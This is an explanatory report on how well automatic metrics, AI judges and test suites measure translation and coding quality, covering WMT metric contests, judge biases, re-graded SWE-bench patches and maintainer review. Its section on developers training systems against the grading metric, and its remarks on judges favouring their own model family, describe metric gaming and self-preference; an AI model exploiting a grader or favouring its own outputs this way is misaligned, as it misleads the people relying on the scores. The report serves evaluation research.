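where *B* is a penalty for translations that are shorter than the reference. As *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) explains, BLEU only counts matches for words the machine wrote, and the penalty partly makes up for ignoring what it left out.

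Suppose the reference is "The meeting was put off until Monday because of the storm". One system writes "Due to the storm, they postponed the meeting to Monday". The meaning is right, but no run of three words matches the reference, so *p*₃ is zero and so is the BLEU score. Another system copies the reference exactly, except that it writes "Sunday" instead of "Monday". It gives the wrong day, but it matches 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 runs of four, so its BLEU score is 0.70.

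Developers usually add up the matches over a whole test set, so a paraphrase that misses the reference wording does little harm if every system loses about as many matches this way. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, reviewed 284 correlations from 34 papers and similarly concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems, its original purpose, but not to judge individual texts, evaluate anything other than translation, or test scientific hypotheses.

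Even for whole systems, BLEU's usefulness depended on what kinds of system were competing. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) notes that BLEU's correlation with human ratings for translation between English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016, although the metric itself hardly changed. The correlation was low for most of 2006 to 2012, possibly because some strong systems used hand-written rules and tended to get low BLEU scores.

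### Two bad systems in a field of 22

In 2019, when most competitors were neural networks, BLEU scores for 22 English–German systems had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings. Mathur and colleagues showed that two very poor systems accounted for much of this correlation. They divided the distance between each system's human rating and the median by a robust estimate of the spread, and removed systems as outliers if the result was above 2.5.

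| Metric and languages | Correlation, all systems | Correlation, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English–German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| BLEU, English–Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| YiSi-2, English–German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, Gujarati–English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The scores from YiSi-2, which compares a translation's meaning with the source text and needs no reference translation, separated one terrible system from the rest but gave no useful information about the others. In an invented example of the same effect, four good systems have human ratings of 80, 82, 84 and 86 and BLEU scores of 30, 33, 33 and 30, so the correlation is zero. Adding a fifth system with a rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 10 raises the correlation to 0.98.

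Removing outliers also narrows the range of quality, which lowers any correlation, and BLEU's remaining 0.81 for English–German is still fairly high. Mathur and colleagues were also cautious about an earlier finding that metrics fail among the best systems. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was perfect for the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 for the top four. Correlations among any four systems of similar quality vary this widely, so the data could not show that metrics were less accurate for good systems in particular.

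The study also examined 1,362 pairs of systems, because researchers usually want to know whether one system is better than another. When two BLEU scores differed significantly but by less than three points, people saw no significant difference in more than half the cases. Even for gaps of three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Published papers commonly reported improvements of one or two points. Checking several metrics prevented only some of these mistakes, because more than half of the mistakes made with any one of the five metrics studied also occurred with all the others.

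### The 2025 contest

Mathur and colleagues recommended replacing BLEU with chrF, which counts shared runs of letters, or with YiSi-1 or ESIM, which use neural networks to compare the translation's meaning with the reference's. Many researchers went further and adopted learned metrics such as COMET, networks trained on past human ratings. In WMT's 2022 contest, learned metrics took the top places and BLEU came 19th out of 20.

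The newest approach uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. The model reads the source text and the translation, sometimes with a reference translation, and gives a score or a list of errors. It needs no training on human ratings. For the 2025 contest, the organisers gave 12 such models the same prompt and compared them with learned metrics and older baselines.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report two kinds of agreement with people. Agreement on systems is roughly the share of pairs of translation systems that a metric puts in the same order as people do, adjusted for how certain each difference is. Agreement on single translations compares different translations of the same passage, and counts how often the metric and the human rater agree on which is better or that they are equal. These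 are averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

| Metric or judge | How it works | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF | shared letter sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
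| Claude 4 | language model as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-V2 | language model as judge, ten scores combined | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| TASER-Ref | reasoning model as judge, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |

Of the 45 entries in this comparison, GPT-4.1 agreed most with human ratings of translation systems. Its agreement was also 0.849 without the adjustment for certainty, equivalent to a Kendall correlation of about 0.70. But on single translations it scored slightly lower than a baseline (0.494) that was deliberately not given the source text and so could not check whether the translation was accurate.

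Averaging explains part of this contrast, because a judge's random errors on hundreds of passages largely cancel out. It also helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found that coverage could rank language models but not their individual test suites. Another example is FACET, a judge entered in the 2026 contest by Kim, Park and Kim (2026, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*). An extra check for consistent names and terms changed 10.1% of its scores for individual passages, but the overall ranking of systems stayed the same.

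Ties probably explain much of the rest. Another handicapped baseline was given only the source text, so it had to give every translation of a passage the same score. Its agreement on single translations was 0.193, which suggests that human ratings were tied in about 19% of comparisons. Random guessing that never called a tie would therefore score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored lower, but it ranked systems very well, so it can hardly have been choosing the wrong translation most of the time. More likely, it gave many translations the same round number. The organisers' scoring method can treat small differences as ties, but it cannot break existing ties.

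GEMBA-V2's result fits this explanation. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than GPT-4.1, but combined ten scores for each translation, which makes finer distinctions and reduces noise. Its agreement on single translations was 0.533. The prompts also differed, so averaging may not be the only reason for the result. Giving the TASER judge a reference translation also raised its agreement, from 0.499 to 0.549 on single translations and from 0.833 to 0.846 on systems.

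These figures do not overturn the 2022 results on learned metrics. The organisers had chosen difficult source texts, longer passages and a wider variety of languages, and Lavie and colleagues say the older metrics' strong performance needs more analysis. One of their checks explains some of the learned metrics' decline.

### When developers train against the metric

Some developers build a translation system using the same learned metric that later scores it. They may use the metric's score as the reward in training, or have the system produce many translations and keep the one with the highest score. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which covers the 2025 translation contest, warned that its ranking by automatic metrics might favour systems that choose among candidates in this way, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

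Lavie and colleagues repeated their comparison using only translation systems unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with human ratings of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and agreement for another metric, HW-TSC, rose from 0.557 to 0.652. Agreement for BLEU, chrF and GPT-4.1 barely changed. Few developers still optimise for BLEU, so Goodhart's law now affects its scores less than those of its successors.

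Even without the tuned systems, COMET-22 only matched BLEU, so tuning was only part of the problem. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The same advice would apply to a language model used as a judge. GPT-4.1's stable result shows that few of the 2025 systems had learned to exploit it, but doesn't rule out that a system could.

### Position, length and family

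Judges can favour features of an answer other than its quality, such as its position. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, and a judge comparing their answers picks whichever comes first in 20% of cases and otherwise chooses fairly. The chatbot that always comes first will win 60% of the comparisons. Repeating each comparison with the order reversed brings its share back to 50%, but this doubles the number of judgements, and the verdicts on those 20% of pairs still provide no useful information about quality. The WMT judges avoid this problem by scoring each translation separately.

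Length is harder to correct for. In translation, the source text limits how long a good answer can be, but an answer to an open question can always be made longer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described how a network trained to imitate human ratings may learn to reward length. Researchers can fit a model that predicts the judge's choice from the difference in length, then estimate which answer would win if both were equally long. But this correction also removes credit that a longer answer earned by including more useful information. Chen and colleagues raised the same objection to holding the size of a test suite fixed when judging coverage.

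A judge may also score text from its own family of models too highly. Researchers need human ratings of the same answers to detect this bias, because that family's answers may be better. If a judge gives its own family 85 points and a rival 80, while people give them 82 and 81, the family leads by five points in the judge's scores but by one in the human scores, so the estimated bias is four points.

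FACET's rankings show why the human ratings matter. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, ranked OpenAI's GPT 5.5 close to the top, with a mean rank of 4.6 across 21 language pairs. It ranked two smaller OpenAI models, GPT OSS 120B and 20B, much lower, at 18.4 and 26.6, so it does not favour every OpenAI model. But for Ladin, a language with few speakers, it ranked GPT OSS 120B first and a translation written from scratch by a person fifteenth. That could reflect a preference for related models or poor knowledge of Ladin.

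One entry in the 2025 contest, UvA-MT, used the same model to translate and to judge, so it graded its own work. Its agreement with human ratings of systems was only 0.466. Preference for its own translations does not seem to be the main reason, since agreement fell further, to 0.374, when the comparison used mostly general-purpose models and public services.

FACET may also be biased towards post-edited translations, in which a person corrects a machine's output. It ranked them first or second in all six language pairs that included them, while translations that people wrote from scratch had a mean rank of 13.3. For Czech into German and Czech into Vietnamese, which included both kinds, the post-edited translation came first and the one written from scratch came fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that post-edited text may be more polished, or that the judge may penalise translations that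 depart from the structure of the source.

Human ratings from 2025 give some support to both explanations. People ranked the Czech–German reference, which a professional had translated from scratch, only ninth to twelfth out of 21, so a low rank for such work can be fair. But they ranked the Estonian and Icelandic references above every machine, whereas FACET ranked the 2026 from-scratch translation into Estonian ninth and the one into Icelandic eighth. This gives some reason to suspect bias, but the texts and competitors had changed, so the comparison can't measure it.

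### What people can and cannot settle

Language models can grade far more text than people can. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) scored the official 2026 test data with GPT-5.4, using about 68 million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 11 million of output. They kept the cost down by asking for a score without a list of errors or an explanation, and by grading up to 20 passages at a time. By contrast, the 2025 organisers had people rate only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most.

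Smaller AI judges may be enough. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of translation systems more closely than older learned metrics did. The findings of the 2026 contest, listed in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page as *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, point the same way.

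An AI judge can also be more consistent than a person. FACET uses settings meant to give the same answer every time, and GEMBA-V2 averages out variation between runs. Neither method removes a bias that affects every run in the same direction.

Human raters disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can appear to do. In 2025, two annotators rated most translations from 0 to 100. Lavie and colleagues measured how well the second annotator's scores and each judge's scores could identify the translations that the first annotator had scored below 10. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of these translations that were found with the share of flagged translations that were flagged correctly.

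| Translation from English into | Second annotator | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 77% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 73% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 61% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 19% |
| Russian | 13% | 15% | 16% |

In the first three languages, some systems had answered in the wrong language, dialect or script, and people spotted this much more reliably than the judges did. In the other three, the second annotator was no better, or hardly better, than a judge at predicting which translations the first would find terrible. A judge can therefore be useful without agreeing closely with one person, but the Icelandic results don't show that a judge can replace people checking Bhojpuri.

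Poor references also reduce BLEU's agreement with human ratings. Its agreement on systems was 0.151 higher on average where people had rated the reference highly than where they had rated it poorly. For GPT-4.1, which did not use references, the difference was only 0.030. According to WMT (2026), that year's references came from post-editing or from synthetic generation and selection instead of translation from scratch. They may therefore resemble machine output more closely, which could raise the scores of systems similar to those used to make them.

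Lavie and colleagues also estimated how large a lead must be before people are likely to notice it. Two systems' BLEU scores usually differed significantly once the gap reached 0.87 points, but the gap had to reach 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human ratings would also differ significantly. For GPT-4.1's scores, the corresponding gaps were 1.5 and 6.1 points. A developer who tests only whether the judge's scores differ significantly can therefore be confident of an improvement that human readers would not notice.

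## Re-grading coding benchmark passes with stronger tests and human review

Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved when the AI model's program passes a test suite. A wrong program can pass if the suite has gaps (a false pass), and a correct program can fail if the tests are too strict (a false failure). Researchers estimate how common these errors are by re-grading the same programs with extra tests or by having people read the code.

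False passes raise a score and false failures lower it, so a score can look accurate when both are common. With *Q* again standing for the share of tasks that a model really solves, let *f* be the share of wrong programs that the tests accept and *g* the share of correct programs that they reject. The score is then

*S* = *Q*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *Q*)*f*.

Suppose the tests pass 20% of wrong solutions (*f*) and fail 10% of correct ones (*g*). A model that correctly solves 60% of the tasks then scores 62%, and about one in eight of its passes is false. A model that correctly solves 80% scores 76%. The errors shrink the gap between the two models from 20 points to 14, but the better model still ranks first. The order can change if the tests miss one model's mistakes more often than the other's.

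### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021 together with Codex, a model that solved 28.8% of its 164 Python problems. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that early benchmarks of this kind are now saturated, so HumanEval is mainly of historical interest. Its problems had an average of 9.6 tests each. One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. It passed anyway because the results for the original test inputs happened to come out in the right order.

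*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool for finding such mistakes. EvalPlus used ChatGPT to generate about 30 inputs per problem, then produced many more by slightly changing those, such as by removing an item from a list. A reference solution supplied the expected answers. The added inputs raised the average to 764 tests per problem.

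Almost all the scores of the 26 models fell on the stronger tests. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, went from two points behind ChatGPT to nearly four points ahead, a lead of six problems. The ranking stayed mostly the same, and the models that changed places had similar scores to begin with.

Running hundreds of tests on every program is slow, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller set. They kept the original tests and added just enough new ones to match the full set on a chosen measure. The measures they tried were branch coverage of the reference solution, the mutants detected, and the wrong programs from other models that failed the tests.

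| Tests used | Average tests per problem | GPT-4's score | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Added by branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Added by mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Added by other models' mistakes | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Full set | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

The tests added for coverage ran every branch that the full set ran, but they produced only a fifth of the fall in these two models' scores. Tests added to catch mutants produced roughly 40% of it, although for most of the weaker models they did no better than the coverage tests. Tests added because they caught other models' mistakes produced about 80%, probably because different models often fail in similar ways.

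Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests had exposed the error. If one of them had used that date and taken the reference solution's output as the expected answer, it would have failed correct programs and passed any with the same error.

### Wrong patches that pass on SWE-bench

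SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and an issue, which is a written bug report or change request, and must produce a patch that resolves it. The patch is then checked with tests from the project's own fix, which the model does not see. Some of these tests fail before the fix and must pass afterwards, and others check that the patch has not broken anything else.

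OpenAI hired 93 developers to check the tasks and released the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents as a more reliable measure. The developers looked for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject valid patches, both of which cause false failures. It is much harder to tell from reading a test suite which wrong patches it would accept. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined one GPT-4 agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and judged 12.5% of them incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete.

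In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests and looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. Two of the researchers then reviewed each difference. They found that 26 of the 500 tasks had inadequate tests, and that 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. In one task, a plotting library had to handle data missing from either of two inputs, but the original test only covered data missing from both.

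They also found that the program that reads SWE-bench's test results often misread them, for example when one test's output ran over two lines. Fixing the program exposed 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passes, so a benchmark can record a false pass even when its test is good.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied the passing patches of three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests intended to reveal differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the fix.

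A difference in behavior does not prove that a patch is wrong, because an issue often has several acceptable solutions. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. The AI patch skipped the check whenever the option was off, so the library would also accept coordinates that really were imaginary. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by about six points.

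The largest re-grading so far, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found more wrong passes. It rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. GPT-5 first wrote new tests for each task, then added tests for relevant code that no test had run. It also wrote mutants that were more elaborate than the usual one-line change. Each was a plausible but wrong version of the developers' fix that still passed the original tests. When the new tests also missed a mutant, GPT-5 wrote another test to reject it.

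The first set of new tests lowered the agents' scores by 10.3 points on average. Adding tests for uncovered code brought the drop to 11.3 points, and adding tests based on mutants brought it to 14.6. As with HumanEval, tests based on mutants exposed more wrong programs than tests based on coverage, but most of the drop came from simply having a language model write more tests.

Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable. The researchers found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied too closely to the developers' own solution, and they corrected those tests. Some of the remaining cases are still debatable. One issue asked for a change to how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches failed a new test because they did not convert non-text passwords, such as whole numbers, to text. The developers' fix did, but the issue, as the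 paper summarises it, did not mention such passwords.

### Level and order

The scores in these studies changed much more than the rankings. The table shows the results from SWE-ABS, which applied both sets of extra tests to the same 30 agents.

| Extra tests | Passing patches rejected | Average fall in score | Rank correlation with the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 1.0% | 0.7 points | 0.98 |
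| SWE-ABS, leaving out the 53 tasks | 15.2% | 11.2 points | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS, with those tests corrected | 19.8% | 14.6 points | 0.82 |

A Spearman correlation of 0.82 among 30 agents means that agents typically moved about five places. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth, while the runner-up lost only 12 points and took the lead. However, the original top five were within 2.4 points (12 tasks) of each other, so modest differences in their false passes were enough to reorder them. These were the 30 best agents, and the correlation would probably be higher in a group with a wider range of ability.

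UTBoost's own 2025 results showed an even smaller effect. Eleven of 45 agents changed rank on SWE-bench Verified, and the top two fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%. Developers can use the old leaderboard to tell strong agents from weak ones, but a lead of one or two points is unreliable, and so is the score as an estimate of how many issues an agent really resolves.

A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9%, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

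### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and every frontier model OpenAI tested showed signs of contamination.

The first reason comes from an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior missing from the description.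 For example, one fix for the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the benchmark described only one to the model.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, a level at which a model's failures reflect the benchmark's tests more than the model's ability.

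METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found far fewer false failures. It asked developers to review 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of the 27 issues. The two results are compatible because an overly strict test causes a false failure only when the patch is otherwise correct, and most failing patches from weaker models are wrong. As models improve, *Q* rises in the formula above, so there are fewer wrong programs that the tests could pass and more correct ones that they could fail.

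OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work can pass. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, while groups of five engineers counted 249.

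### What coverage of a benchmark's tests can show

A benchmark's developers can easily measure how much of each reference solution their tests run. Any line of the solution that no test runs is a definite gap, because a model could get that part wrong and still pass. Measuring coverage of the surrounding code would also help find the gap that Wang and colleagues exposed by running test files that the benchmark leaves out.

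Measuring coverage of the model's patch can reveal untested code that coverage of the reference solution would not show. In 27.3% of the differing patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, the AI had changed more of the program's behavior than the developers had. Tests written for the developers' fix may never run that additional code.

High coverage is much less informative. ChatGPT's program for finding common elements returned them in the wrong order, an error that tests can miss even if they run every branch. A patch can also omit a case altogether, and SWE-ABS found that 35% of the wrong patches it classified were incomplete in some way.

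Coverage doesn't detect false failures either. Even if the pylint tests ran every line of the developers' fix, they would still reject a correct patch for using a different name. To find that kind of error, somebody has to write a different correct solution and check whether it passes.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

A patch that passes every reasonable test may still not be good enough to use. An open-source project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. They check that the change is correct, readable and consistent with the project's conventions.

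In August 2025, METR compared test results with code review by its own staff, using one model and 18 tasks. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

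The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 points below the models' benchmark scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

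The adjustment is imprecise. With 47 patches, the 95% margin of error on the 68% baseline is about 13 points either way, so the adjusted score in this example could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to reject good patches from people and from AI.

Disagreements over style do not seem to explain the whole gap. METR also asked the maintainers to estimate each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and counted any patch rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human patches met this more lenient standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still about half of their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, while others had problems only with quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches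 went from failing the tests to failing on quality alone, so the benchmark score improved considerably while the share that maintainers would merge barely changed.

A more serious objection is that the models had only one attempt. Human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR compared the models' first drafts with human patches that projects had already accepted. METR says the results do not show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. An agent might need only a minute to address a reviewer's comment about style. Still, the study shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that an agent will produce a mergeable patch for 60% of issues without help.

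The maintainers were told that the patches passed automated tests, could not run those tests themselves, and were asked not to penalize missing tests. The last instruction favored the models. The study also covers only small changes, since the developers' fixes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier study.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgement into a repeatable benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). For each task, maintainers specify in advance what they would require before merging a solution. A patch that misses any blocking requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria it meets, including less important matters of quality.

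Ordinary tests check most of the behavior. To reduce false failures, a language model can adapt the tests to a patch that uses different names or wording. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. Rules limit which files a patch may change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Before a task is accepted, its author looks for both kinds of grading error by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and to fail with a good one.

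Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but they describe this once as a reduction in false passes and once as a reduction in all misclassifications. Whether a rejection counts as an error also depends on the standard. In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocking requirement because a later change to the function could separate the lines. This would be a false failure if only behavior counted, but a maintainer might reasonably refuse to merge the patch.

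Fixing the requirements in advance keeps a maintainer's mood from affecting the result, but another maintainer might have chosen different requirements.

The latest version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), was released in October with larger tasks and 43% more blocking requirements. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request did not mention, while OpenAI treated tests for unmentioned behavior as a flaw in SWE-bench Verified. The two cases differ in whether a competent developer could infer the requirement from the request and the code, though people can disagree about that.

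| Model | Rank on FrontierCode 1.1 | Score on 1.1 | Rank on FrontierCode 2.0 | Score on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 3 | 50.0% | 6 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 4 | 47.6% | 3 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 47.5% | 4 | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 6 | 47.0% | 5 | 24.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 44.2% | 8 | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 | 43.9% | 7 | 19.3% |

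The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.83, about the same as that between the original and strengthened tests on SWE-bench Verified. The top two models kept their places, and SWE-2 moved the most, falling from third to sixth. The new version also separates the models more clearly, with scores spanning 28 points instead of 11.

Cognition has an interest in the benchmark because SWE-2 is its own model, and *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had promoted the model with its score on version 1.1. The company still published a result that made SWE-2 look worse. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0, so the fall in SWE-2's score is not good evidence that Cognition had tuned it to the old version.

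Outsiders cannot easily check the grading because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. The research group Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but it labels the earlier version of FrontierCode "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

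## Whether benchmark scores predict other tests and results in use

A better grader can show how many of a benchmark's tasks a model really solved, but few people care about those particular tasks. A company buying a coding agent wants to know how well it will work on the company's own code, and perhaps on its contracts and spreadsheets. That depends on the gap between *Q*, the model's real success rate on the benchmark's tasks, and *A*, its success rate on all the tasks people want it for.

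### One component behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A benchmark score therefore predicts how models rank in other categories almost as well as it predicts how they rank in its own.

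Researchers often summarise such data with principal component analysis. This method gives each benchmark a weight and adds up the weighted scores, choosing the weights so that the total, called the first component, accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If *k* standardised benchmarks all have the same positive correlation *ρ* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

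(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*.

For 12 benchmarks, the share is 8% if they are unrelated, 54% if *ρ* is 0.5, and 81% if *ρ* is 0.79.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. Using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they could predict from simple benchmarks how well GPT-4 would perform on agent tasks.

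Later studies found similar shares. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for a single factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, for a more varied set of benchmarks that includes video and computer use. The common component is still strong enough for Epoch AI to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

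Zhu also tested prediction directly by hiding four of the 12 benchmarks, one at a time, and predicting each one's scores from the other 11. These four imitate paid professional work or tasks that involve many steps with tools. A simple average of the other 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a more detailed summary explained 81%. An average of existing benchmarks is therefore a good first guess at how a model will score on a similar new one. However, the test predicted benchmark scores rather than results in use, and three of the 11 predictors also tested this kind of work.

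### Why unrelated abilities can rise together

Benchmark scores can correlate because the models that do well on both tests were trained with more computing power and data, even if the abilities tested have nothing else in common. Here are invented scores for six models on two tests.

| Model | Training compute | Coding score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | 30 | 40 |
| B | low | 35 | 35 |
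| C | low | 40 | 30 |
| D | high | 70 | 80 |
| E | high | 75 | 75 |
| F | high | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, the Pearson correlation between coding and law scores is 0.92, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variance. Kendall's coefficient is only 0.2, because among models with equal compute, the one with the higher coding score always has the lower law score. A buyer who used coding scores to choose between D, E and F for legal work would pick the one with the lowest law score.

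Real scores follow compute closely. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each model family, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an *R*² above 0.9. In Zhu's data, where most model sizes were unpublished, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Newer models usually have more compute, more data and better training methods, so release date partly reflects real progress. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to correlate more strongly, because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank the same way on almost any test.

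Model size explains only part of the correlation between benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 language and reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval included no change.

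Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a model that improves at it gets better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce much the same scores. The second-largest component, which was only borderline significant, gives slight support to the contingent view. It separates Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on tasks as agents but less well on vision and advanced maths, from several OpenAI models. This pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

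In a deep world, a high score on popular benchmarks is good evidence that a model will cope with an unusual task, but in a contingent world it may be weak evidence if no developer has prepared for that task. Preparation does affect some rankings. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that two sets of maths problems ranked models differently at first, but much more similarly after every model received the same kind of practice.

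### Tests that share a name

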